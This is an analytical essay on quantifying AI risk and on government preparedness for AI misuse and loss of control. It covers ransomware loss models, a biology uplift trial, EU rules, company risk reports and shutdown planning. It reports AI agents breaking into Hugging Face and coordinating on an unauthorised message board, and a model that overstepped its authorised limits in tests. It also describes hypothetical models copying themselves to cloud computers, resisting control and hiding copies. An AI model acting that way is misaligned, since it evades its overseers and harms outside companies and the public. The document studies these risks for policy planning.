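| | Little or no AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
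|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attacks per gang each year | 200 | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Total loss a year | $102m | $103m ($9m–$1.7bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

The $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses, while the $103 million is the most likely value in a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The similarity of these first two totals therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference.

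Murray and colleagues produced the table's figures for AI by having a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. Nine of the 43 human experts they approached agreed to take part, and those nine estimated the effect of AI only in the ransomware scenario, which still required 50 sets of estimates from each person. The human experts expected AI to increase the total risk by much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

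The estimated risk was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without it in seven of the nine scenarios, and lower in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The two decreases were partly due to a flaw in the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the largest losses and lowered the average.

The baseline fared better in a rough check. It implies that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If all the roughly 3,000 people in this business earned at the same rate, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, while one firm counted $813 million worldwide in 2024. This suggests that the ransom estimate is the right order of magnitude, but ransoms are only a fifth of the modelled loss.

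Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. That seems right, but even a range this wide can settle some choices. Suppose a tenth of the loss comes from criminals who use one company's model, and a new filter would prevent half of that loss. If the filter costs $400,000 a year, it breaks even when the total loss is $8 million, just below the bottom of the range, so it is worth buying. If it costs $20 million a year, it breaks even at $400 million, and the estimate doesn't show whether to buy it.

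### What one release adds

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm the release would add. The cyber report compares a world in which attackers have full use of AI with one in which they have almost none. If criminals already use a rival's equally good model, one more may add little harm, though many small additions can add up to a lot. The release also adds less than the report's estimate if the company's safeguards work, because the report assumes attackers can get round them.

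An individual company also can't tell from general forecasts of AI risk what would change if it kept its model off the market. The specialists whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 dangers, assuming no new protections, but those figures are about AI as a whole.

The cyber report also leaves out how defenders would respond. If a new model helps firms repair their software faster than it helps gangs break in, its release could reduce the loss. Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders. That expectation is a reason for caution at first, but it doesn't show what would happen after a year.

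The estimates may also be too low because the method doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more criminals. Suppose there is an even chance that AI triples both or changes neither. The loss is then nine times the baseline in half of the cases and equal to it in the other half, so the average is five times the baseline. An analyst who treats the two changes as unrelated would get only four times the baseline.

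Murray and colleagues also accept that their method probably underestimates risks in which rare disasters cause most of the harm. They would model those separately.

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported that 22 experts at a workshop did not agree on the best method. Engineers can estimate the risk from a nuclear reactor partly because they can list most of the ways it might fail, but a general-purpose AI system has too many uses for such a list. Murray and two of his co-authors on the cyber report also co-wrote this paper, so it isn't an outside review of their work. The paper lists open questions but gives no new estimates of harm, so the 2025 figures remain an early attempt that nobody has tested against later losses.

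There is still a good case for publishing numbers. If a company predicts that AI will multiply ransomware losses by ten and they hardly change, everyone can see that the prediction was wrong. The error would be much harder to see if the company had predicted only a "significant" increase.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Trials with people provide better evidence about uplift than benchmarks do, but a trial result is not a probability of harm either. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants tried five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

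The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Five people in the internet group did (6.6 per cent), and four in the AI group (5.2 per cent).

Too few people finished for the trial to distinguish a useless model from a fairly helpful one. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

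The AI group did better, however, on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. The AI group also got further through almost every stage of the work. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

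An example shows what these figures could mean for a release. In this example, 20 groups a year each have a 0.1 per cent chance of making a biological weapon without AI, and a government will accept 0.01 extra successes a year. The example assumes, for now, that the estimate for one task applies to the whole attack.

| Uplift | Extra successes a year if the baseline is 0.02 | Extra successes a year if the baseline is 0.2 |
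|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | −0.005 | −0.05 |
| 1.42 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| 2.62 | 0.032 | 0.32 |

At the lower baseline, the central estimate is within the limit, but the upper estimate is more than three times the limit. At the higher baseline, the central estimate is eight times the limit.

The table's assumption is doubtful. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three stages, the overall chance would rise by a factor of 2.9. But Hong and colleagues estimate a factor of only 1.32 for the three central tasks together, probably because the same able people tend to succeed at all three, with or without AI.

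The 5.2 per cent is even further from a probability of harm. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials. They did the tasks separately, never had to turn the results into a weapon, and weren't trying to hurt anyone. A release decision would need estimates for all of these things, and for how many people would try, how many the safeguards would stop, and how much help they could get elsewhere.

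Current models could be more dangerous than the trial suggests, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst case. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and the models often gave wrong answers on one of the central tasks. People with more practice, or with a model that makes fewer mistakes, might do much better. By early October 2026 nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with that year's models. Even a quick trial will usually be out of date by the time it is published, and two of the companies released new models before this trial had finished.

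The trial also tested expert forecasts. Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the central tasks. The forecast for the AI group was about five times too high. This is only one case, but the six-step method depends on the same kind of judgement, and its users will seldom have a trial to check their estimates against.

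### Does EU law ask for a number?

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate both. The dangers it covers include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

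A developer may give the estimate in words instead of numbers, describing a harm as "unlikely" and its impact as "high". The UK's risk grid attaches a range of percentages to each band of likelihood, but the Code has no common scale, so one company could call a probability "unlikely" that another calls "moderate".

The Code also calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk without defining them. As Jackson and colleagues point out, there is no agreement on what the state of the art is. They similarly complain that California's AI safety law and the commitments that 16 developers made in Seoul in 2024 call for developers to assess risks but largely leave them to decide how.

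A developer that signs the Code decides whether a risk is acceptable using tiers based mainly on what a model can do. It may add risk estimates to these tiers, and it must leave a safety margin. It can release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The developer therefore has to make some judgement of likelihood, but its final decision can still depend largely on capability tests.

This is a reasonable compromise while the estimates are so poor, since requiring an exact probability would mostly produce invented ones. But the Code could still call for a range of percentages. A regulator that read "between 0.01 and 1 per cent a year" would know how unsure the company was, and could work out whether the safeguards were worth their cost across that range.

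### What does "low" risk mean?

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under version 3, the company publishes risk reports, which are meant to bring together what its models can do, how they might cause harm and how well its safeguards work, in order to assess the overall risk, which a list of test scores can't do.

One of the risks is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Before the new policy, Anthropic tried out this kind of assessment on Claude Opus 4 in its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The report rated the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible".

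Anthropic had two main reasons. It thought the model probably didn't have consistent dangerous goals and wasn't capable of complex sabotage without getting caught. The second reason is close to a sufficiency test. Testers can assume a model wants to cause harm, tell it to try, and see whether the monitoring catches it. If the monitoring would catch any such model, the chance that this one has bad goals matters much less. The first reason is a judgement of likelihood, and it becomes more important as models get better at avoiding detection.

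"Low" is still hard to use without a figure. If a catastrophe would cause a $1 trillion loss, a reader who takes "low" to mean a 1 in 100 chance would expect an average loss of $10 billion, while one who takes it to mean 1 in 100,000 would expect $10 million. Both could accept everything in the report and still disagree about whether to release the model. Anthropic could say which of these readings is closer to what it means, even if it can't justify a precise number.

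Part of the difficulty is choosing what to compare the model with. For ransomware, analysts can start from the attacks that criminals carry out without AI. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no such baseline, because it can't happen without AI. One solution is to compare two AI systems. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) asked experts how much more likely a person is to make a decision that undermines human control when the AI advising them is secretly pursuing its own goals than when it isn't.

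The probability of harm might be lower than it first seems, because a failed attempt at persuasion could reduce it. The same paper points out that bad arguments can make a human supervisor more suspicious. A company would still have to estimate how likely its own model is to have such goals.

### Two decisions at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, which it had just classed as Critical for cyberattacks, and shelved the planned release of a closely related model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

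OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before offering it more widely (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), and planned to let only a small group of testers use its full cyber abilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The Critical label had already determined which safeguards the model needed, but OpenAI's claim that those safeguards reduced the risk enough for release also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model and how often they would succeed.

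The restrictions work partly by changing those numbers. Suppose 100 million people use the public version, 1 in 100,000 of them tries to get help with an attack, and the safeguards fail in 1 attempt in 200. That makes 1,000 attempts and five successes. If 2,000 vetted testers can use the full abilities and 1 in 10,000 of them misuses them, the expected number of successes is 0.2. But a successful attack with the full abilities could do far more damage, and if it did more than 25 times as much, the small group would be the larger risk. A criminal might also steal a tester's account, which would raise the expected number of successes above 0.2.

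OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have depended more on the model failing a standard than on an estimate of harm. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI could establish that from the tests alone, without estimating how much harm the model would do once customers were using it.

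To decide how often a model may overstep its limits before it counts as unreliable, OpenAI has to consider both how often the model oversteps and how much damage it does when that happens. If a model oversteps in 1 task in 100,000 and customers give it 10 million tasks a day, it will overstep 100 times a day. That might be tolerable if it usually opens a file it didn't need, but not if it sometimes attacks another company's computers, as other OpenAI models did to Hugging Face in July.

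The cost of waiting was also lower for the second model. Customers who can't have GPT-6.1 Astra can still use GPT-6 Astra, so they lose only the improvement. Suppose that improvement is worth $200 million over the delay and a serious incident would cost $10 billion. Waiting is then the better choice if it lowers the chance of such an incident by more than 2 percentage points. If no earlier version were on sale, customers might lose $2 billion, and the break-even would be 20 percentage points. The same failed test could therefore justify shelving an update but still leave a hard decision about a company's first model of that kind.

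## Could a government respond to AI misuse or loss of control?

If a model gets past its developer's safeguards, a government may have to help stop it. A sufficiency test can show whether officials could do so. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. They suggest asking who would detect it if it happened today, which agency would be in charge, and what legal powers could stop it.

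Suppose officials estimate how long each step would take, with these made-up results:

| Step | Hours now | Hours with preparation |
|---|---|---|
| The developer notices the escape and confirms it | 8 | 8 |
| The developer tells the government | 4 | 4 |
| Departments agree which of them is in charge | 6 | 1 |
| Lawyers find a legal power and draft an order | 8 | 3 |
| The cloud company finds the computers and switches them off | 4 | 4 |
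| Total | 30 | 20 |

In this scenario, the model spreads within 24 hours to so many other computers that nobody could find them all. The government's response steps take 30 hours in sequence, so the response finishes 6 hours too late, whether such an escape happens once a decade or once in ten thousand years.

Naming a lead department in advance would save 5 hours, and so would drafting the order in advance. Either change alone would leave the response an hour too slow, but with both it would finish with 4 hours to spare.

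The 24 hours is an assumption too. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a "self-exfiltration window", the period when a capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. The paper calls the window narrow but doesn't say how long it would last. If it lasted 12 hours, even the prepared government would be too late. Officials who plan only for 24 hours have therefore judged that a shorter window is either too unlikely to plan for or too short to respond in.

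### Would anyone notice in time?

Eight hours looks optimistic for the first step. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible.

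METR investigated the agents' behaviour in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The incident shows that a developer can take more than a week to connect an attack with its own systems. It doesn't show how quickly OpenAI would notice a model copying itself, because the agents were breaking into another company. If detection takes nine days, saving 10 hours on the legal work won't make the response timely.

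The delay was much longer in an incident involving the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The access took place on 18 June 2026, and the report reached the government on 10 September, 84 days later. A planner would need to know how much of the delay came before anyone noticed, because better monitoring could shorten that part, while a legal reporting deadline would help only with the time afterwards.

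*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several deadlines for reporting AI incidents. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will give them 72 hours to report safety incidents when its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines of two days for incidents that seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

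The table shows how long the prepared government would take if the developer used all the time allowed, counting from when it confirmed the escape. The other steps take 16 hours.

| Reporting deadline | Total response time |
|---|---|
| California, 24 hours | 40 hours |
| EU code, two days | 64 hours |
| New York, 72 hours | 88 hours |
| EU code, five days | 136 hours |

All four totals are longer than the 24 hours available. The government would need the report within 8 hours of the developer confirming the escape. A worried developer might well call sooner than the law requires, but a company that fears bad publicity has a reason to wait. It might also argue that a model on a rented computer poses no *imminent* risk of injury, so California's 24-hour rule doesn't apply.

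*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would define incidents more broadly. Before deploying a model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", and would then have 24 hours to report anything that weakened a claim in it. The government could then coordinate an emergency response. This definition would cover warning signs that appeared before anyone got hurt, but it might not cover an unreleased model, because the developer might not yet have written a case for it.

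The EU's AI Act also has a reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, in Article 73. The duty probably doesn't cover much yet, because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues describe the duty as in force since 2 August 2026, but the EU had already postponed the rules by then.

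### Who could order a shutdown?

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, reported that the UK government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Gevao explains in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that CLTR wanted a new law to let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models during an emergency. Companies would also have to report serious incidents and would take part in regular exercises.

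Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the CLTR report, told TIME that officials relying on laws 20 or 50 years old might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything". The report made 34 proposals for the UK's long-delayed AI bill. A year later, the government's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) listed no bill on the most advanced AI.

A cloud company might switch off the computers without an order, since few firms would want to host an escaped model. The government's lack of power to order a shutdown matters more if the company doubts the evidence, or if the shutdown would cut off thousands of other customers. An exercise could test this case by having the company refuse the first request.

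It is also unclear who would be in charge. In February 2026 an MP asked what mechanisms coordinated preparations for loss of control across government (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to research by AISI. In a near-identical answer, also published by Parallel Parliament, he mentioned a fund of up to £27 million for research into keeping AI systems to their intended goals. Such research may make an escape less likely, but it doesn't settle who would lead the response to one.

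Narayan added that the government would legislate where there was evidence of serious gaps. A failed timing test would be such evidence, and officials could produce it without waiting for an escape. In September 2026, the House of Commons science committee wrote to Narayan asking for an update on several AI issues, starting with the July escape of OpenAI's agents (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

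The United States has more direct authority over the largest developers, because most of them are American, but its arrangements are also patchy. The Future Society, an advocacy group, notes that California, New York and the EU now require incident reports, but no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. In 2026 President Trump ordered officials to develop classified tests of AI's cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models, according to Tech Policy Press's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Early access could help officials recognise an escaped model, but they would still need someone with the authority to act.

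CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI, the lead agency for AI risks. That would settle which agency is responsible, but an agency that tests models may not have the power to shut down a data centre. LawAI, which studies AI law, has called for mandatory incident reports, the ability to investigate serious incidents and well-defined government capabilities for responding.

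China seems to have a different weakness. Its emergency law divides disaster response into prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery. In February 2025, its national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidance applies the same four phases to generative AI and sets four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues report that regulators moved quickly in early 2026 to restrict OpenClaw, an AI agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies because of data security concerns.

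Zhang and colleagues think China's main gap comes before an emergency, because its rules focus on content and ordinary security problems. They recommend requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and decide in advance what they will do at each capability threshold. This would help officials recognise a dangerous model before it escaped. They compare their approach to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes, so their paper is less helpful for the hours after a model gets out.

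A government's orders may also have no force outside its borders. If a British developer's model copies itself to computers in three other countries, a UK order to a British cloud company may not reach any of them. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, recommends drafting international crisis agreements in advance and leaving difficult questions, such as enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until states are ready to approve the agreements. This would save drafting time in a crisis, but enforcement may be the most important question when governments have only 24 hours to respond.

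### Testing capabilities across many scenarios

Mengesha and colleagues propose testing what governments can do against varied scenarios, because a government that prepares only for a model copying itself might neglect a biological attack. They consider four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

For each class, they chose three questions, each with two possible answers, giving eight combinations. For loss of control, they asked whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself repeatedly. They looked for a scenario to match each combination and chose the most severe if several fitted. Matching scenarios to different combinations prevents a planner from describing the same disaster eight times.

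Without such a method, the list of scenarios can overrepresent one type of threat. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national planning involved terrorism. A capability useful only against terrorists would have helped in 80 per cent of them, however rare terrorism was.

Mengesha and colleagues define a government capability as an action applied to a target, such as cutting off a model's deployment. They listed 65 and planned to rate each one against every scenario with three yes-or-no questions, which they call gates:

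- Is the capability *applicable*, meaning that the scenario creates a need for it?
- Is it *deployable*, meaning that a competent government could improvise it in time?
- Is it *necessary*, meaning that nothing else could realistically take its place?

Raters also score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. Side effects score 1 if they involve only spending money and effort, and 3 if, for example, they cause harm that lasts for years.

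A government can then choose a rule for deciding which capabilities matter most. The table shows when a capability counts under each rule the paper compares.

| Rule | What the capability must do |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | Help at least partly, at a cost of only money and effort |
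| Load-bearing | Help at least partly and have no substitute |
| Worst case | Help at least partly and have no substitute, in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

The capabilities to mobilise government institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this result holds, governments could begin work before they agree on the likelihoods or on how much risk to accept.

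However, part of the agreement comes from how the rules are defined. Four of the five count a capability that helps "at least partly", so a capability that often does so tends to do well under all four. Under the fifth, "decisive only", mobilising institutions counted in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off a model's deployment counted in 32 per cent, the highest share. A government that wants to stop a crisis, and not just help manage it, might therefore choose differently.

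The name "no-regret" is also an overstatement, because the rule leaves out the cost of maintaining a capability in years without a crisis. If a standby team costs £30 million a year and nobody ever needs it, taxpayers may well regret paying for it.

### Twelve of thirteen

The results are only a demonstration. Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they made the ratings themselves instead of asking a large panel of experts. Rating all 65 against 28 scenarios would take 1,820 judgements even with a single rater. They also tried using language models as raters, but think experts would have to check the models' ratings first.

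Some loss-of-control scenarios in the study needed up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, while the biological scenarios needed few. Each of the 12 helped and had no realistic substitute, so a government with only 11 of them might fail completely.

If each necessary capability has a 90 per cent chance of working in a crisis and failures are independent, a response that needs three capabilities succeeds 73 per cent of the time, while one that needs 12 succeeds 28 per cent of the time. These rates assume a crisis is already under way, so the government can use them to judge its readiness without knowing how often crises happen.

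The true number could be higher, because nobody has rated the other 52 capabilities, or lower, if experts found substitutes that the research team missed. The raters had to guess how well many measures would work, since no government has tried them.

Mengesha and colleagues also measured how much governments could improvise. They compared the share of ratings in which a scenario required a capability with the share in which a government could also supply it without preparation. The gap was 62 percentage points for loss of control and 57 for concentration of power, compared with 38 for biological attacks and 36 for cyberattacks. This difference is plausible because public health agencies and cybersecurity teams already exist, whereas no agency has long experience with shutting down escaped AI systems.

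The team gave every scenario the same weight, because weights based on likelihood would bring back the predictions they wanted to avoid. They acknowledge that this isn't neutral, since the choice of scenarios then affects how much each kind of risk counts. For example, suppose a capability helps in all eight cyber scenarios and in none of the 24 others, or 25 per cent of the total. If someone adds eight more cyber scenarios where it helps, that share rises to 40 per cent, although the world is no more dangerous.

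### What the UK already tests

The UK has a similar system for other emergencies. Its National Capabilities Assessment examines whether the government could respond to a crisis, and complements the national risk assessment, which ranks risks by likelihood and impact. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the 2026 capabilities assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and for the first time a red team tried to find faults in it. The Cabinet Office led the work, with support from the Government Office for Science.

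They think this is the only way the UK can currently prepare for a sudden AI crisis, because the risk register treats AI as a long-running risk. They also object that the risk assessment behind the register leaves out risks that are less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year or more than two years away. Those figures come partly from sources published in 2018 and 2021. The current grid uses five years for risks that aren't malicious, so at least part of this criticism may be out of date.

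The capabilities assessment could include an AI escape without estimating its probability, but someone would have to supply the scenario. Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require of every department.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the Government Office for Science in June 2026, describes five ways the world might look by 2030. These scenarios give planners background but don't cover what officials would have to do in a crisis. A description of rapid AI progress, for instance, won't show planners that a shutdown order takes eight hours to draft.

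Mengesha and colleagues found that each of their crises could happen in at least two of the five worlds. But only about 14 per cent fitted the "Slow Burn" world, and most fitted "Take-off" better. An official who expects a slow burn could accept every result in the paper and still think most of the preparations are a poor use of money. The scenarios show what a government would need in each crisis, but people who disagree about the pace of AI progress will also disagree about how likely those crises are.

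### When the model fights back

A government that finds escaped copies of an AI in time still has to stop them without doing more damage than necessary. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND argued in October 2025 that governments urgently needed plans for a loss of control over AI, and outlined how to start. Gruetzemacher describes their work as focused on the institutions and governance a response would require, while he is more concerned with what those institutions would switch off.

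He separates accidents from adversarial cases, in which an AI system deliberately resists control. For accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to intervene, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading when prices crash. For an AI that resists, he recommends increasingly severe measures that stay in place until people confirm that the threat is gone.

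The mildest measures affect at most one data centre. More severe ones cut off groups of data centres or parts of the internet, and the most extreme shut down power and other critical infrastructure, which could endanger billions of people. In the 24-hour example, officials who act early might switch off a few rented machines, but after the model has spread they might have to disconnect whole cloud regions, along with the businesses and hospitals that use them.

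Gruetzemacher suggests using each level of shutdown only when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the shutdown would cause. This works if officials are sure what is happening, but they may have to act on an uncertain alarm. Suppose disconnecting a cloud region would cost £2 billion and prevent a £40 billion loss if a dangerous model is running there. The shutdown is worth it if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 5 per cent. A scenario can therefore show whether officials could disconnect the region in time, but during the crisis they will need a probability to decide whether to do it.

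Switching off the computers may not be enough either. An AI could hide copies of itself on ordinary people's devices and start again when the network returns. Gruetzemacher therefore wants a separate stage, between containing the system and restoring services, in which people find and remove any remaining copies. A government that passed the 24-hour test might still fail at this stage if it could not check that the copies were gone.

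He leaves detection, verification and international coordination outside his framework, and says that the response should work even if detection and verification are poor. This seems optimistic, because even an automatic circuit breaker, which can act without waiting for a minister, needs something to detect the problem and trigger it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), also at RAND, cover more of these topics in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Zhang and colleagues cite their work for the idea that cloud companies could watch for signs of a model copying itself and cut off the hardware it uses.

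Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concentrates on the setting in which people use an AI system, because researchers don't yet understand well how a model's abilities and inclinations contribute to loss of control. This focus is useful for prevention because a company can limit what a model may access without first understanding its inclinations.

The plans identify different gaps because they start from different scenarios:

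| Scenario | What seems to be missing |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model copies itself to rented computers | Fast detection, a department in charge and an order ready to send |
| Someone uses AI to disrupt critical infrastructure in the UK | Legal power to demand information and restrict access to the model |
| AI systems interact too quickly for people to intervene | Automatic circuit breakers, set up in advance |
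| An AI resists control and hides copies of itself | A way to confirm that the copies are gone before restoring services |
| A dangerous model emerges in China | Required tests for catastrophic risks, to provide early warning |

Mengesha and colleagues complain that earlier studies each covered one kind of threat in depth and left out the rest. This seems unfair to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which used three scenarios, including loss of control, to examine whether the US government could detect and respond to AI threats. Three scenarios can still easily miss some kinds of threat, though.

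### What if the crisis isn't on the list?

One objection is that planners will prepare for the scenarios they wrote down and then face a different one. This happened in the UK, where pandemic influenza topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

Mengesha and colleagues reply that a varied set of scenarios helps planners find capabilities that are useful in many crises, including ones nobody has imagined. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this. A planner who had imagined one model copying itself would not have predicted hundreds of agents organising on a secret message board, but responding to either would require many of the same things, such as a way to trace the attack to its source and someone with the authority to stop the agents.

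Their reply is weaker for measures that depend on the details. A list of cloud companies to call is little use if the model is running on home computers. Their scenarios also vary only along the dimensions they chose, which don't include the speed of the crisis, so a planner could match every combination and still have only scenarios that unfold over several days. Adding a fast and a slow version of each would help but double the number of ratings.

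As in the hospital example, a failed test is more informative than a passed one. If a government fails because it needs 30 hours to stop a model, it would also be too slow to stop a similar model that spreads faster. It can therefore fix that weakness without knowing exactly what the next crisis will look like.

Exercises can reveal some of the gaps in a written plan. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" exercise, in which participants acted as senior US national security officials and recommended a response. Like McGuire's earthquake planners, they needed a specific event to respond to. Repeating the exercise with surprises, such as a false report or an unavailable minister, would show whether the plan depends too heavily on the original scenario.

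### Which gap should a government close first?

A government can use these tests to find out that no department is in charge, that the law gives ministers no power to act, or that its response is ten hours too slow, but it can't use them to decide how much to spend on fixing those problems. Mengesha and colleagues accept that their ratings rank priorities without showing how to divide a budget, and that choosing between threats requires a further judgement.

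Suppose stopping an escaped model requires 12 capabilities and the government lacks four, each of which would cost £10 million a year. Buying only three would not help in this scenario, because the response would still fail. Suppose also that an escape would cause a £20 billion loss and a complete response would prevent half of it. Buying all four capabilities, for £40 million a year, is then worthwhile if the chance of an escape is above 0.4 per cent a year.

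The same £40 million might instead prevent £2 billion of losses from an AI-assisted cyberattack. The escape package would prevent five times as much, so the cyber measures should come first if the attack is more than five times as likely as an escape. Officials cannot learn from an exercise how the two likelihoods compare.

Some gaps are cheap enough to close without much debate. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which contacts the government already has with AI companies and foreign regulators. They think both steps would cost little. If the steps took £100,000 of staff time a year and saved £100 million in a crisis, they would be worth taking as long as the annual chance of such a crisis was above one in a thousand.

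Legal powers are harder to value because their main drawbacks aren't financial. A minister with the power to shut down AI services within hours could stop an escaped model, but could also misuse the power, or cut off hospitals and businesses because of a false alarm. Parliament could limit these risks by requiring a judge's approval within a day, or by making the order expire after 48 hours. Officials can test whether such limits would slow the response too much. But to decide whether the power is worth having, Parliament would have to weigh how often ministers would need it against how often they would use it wrongly.
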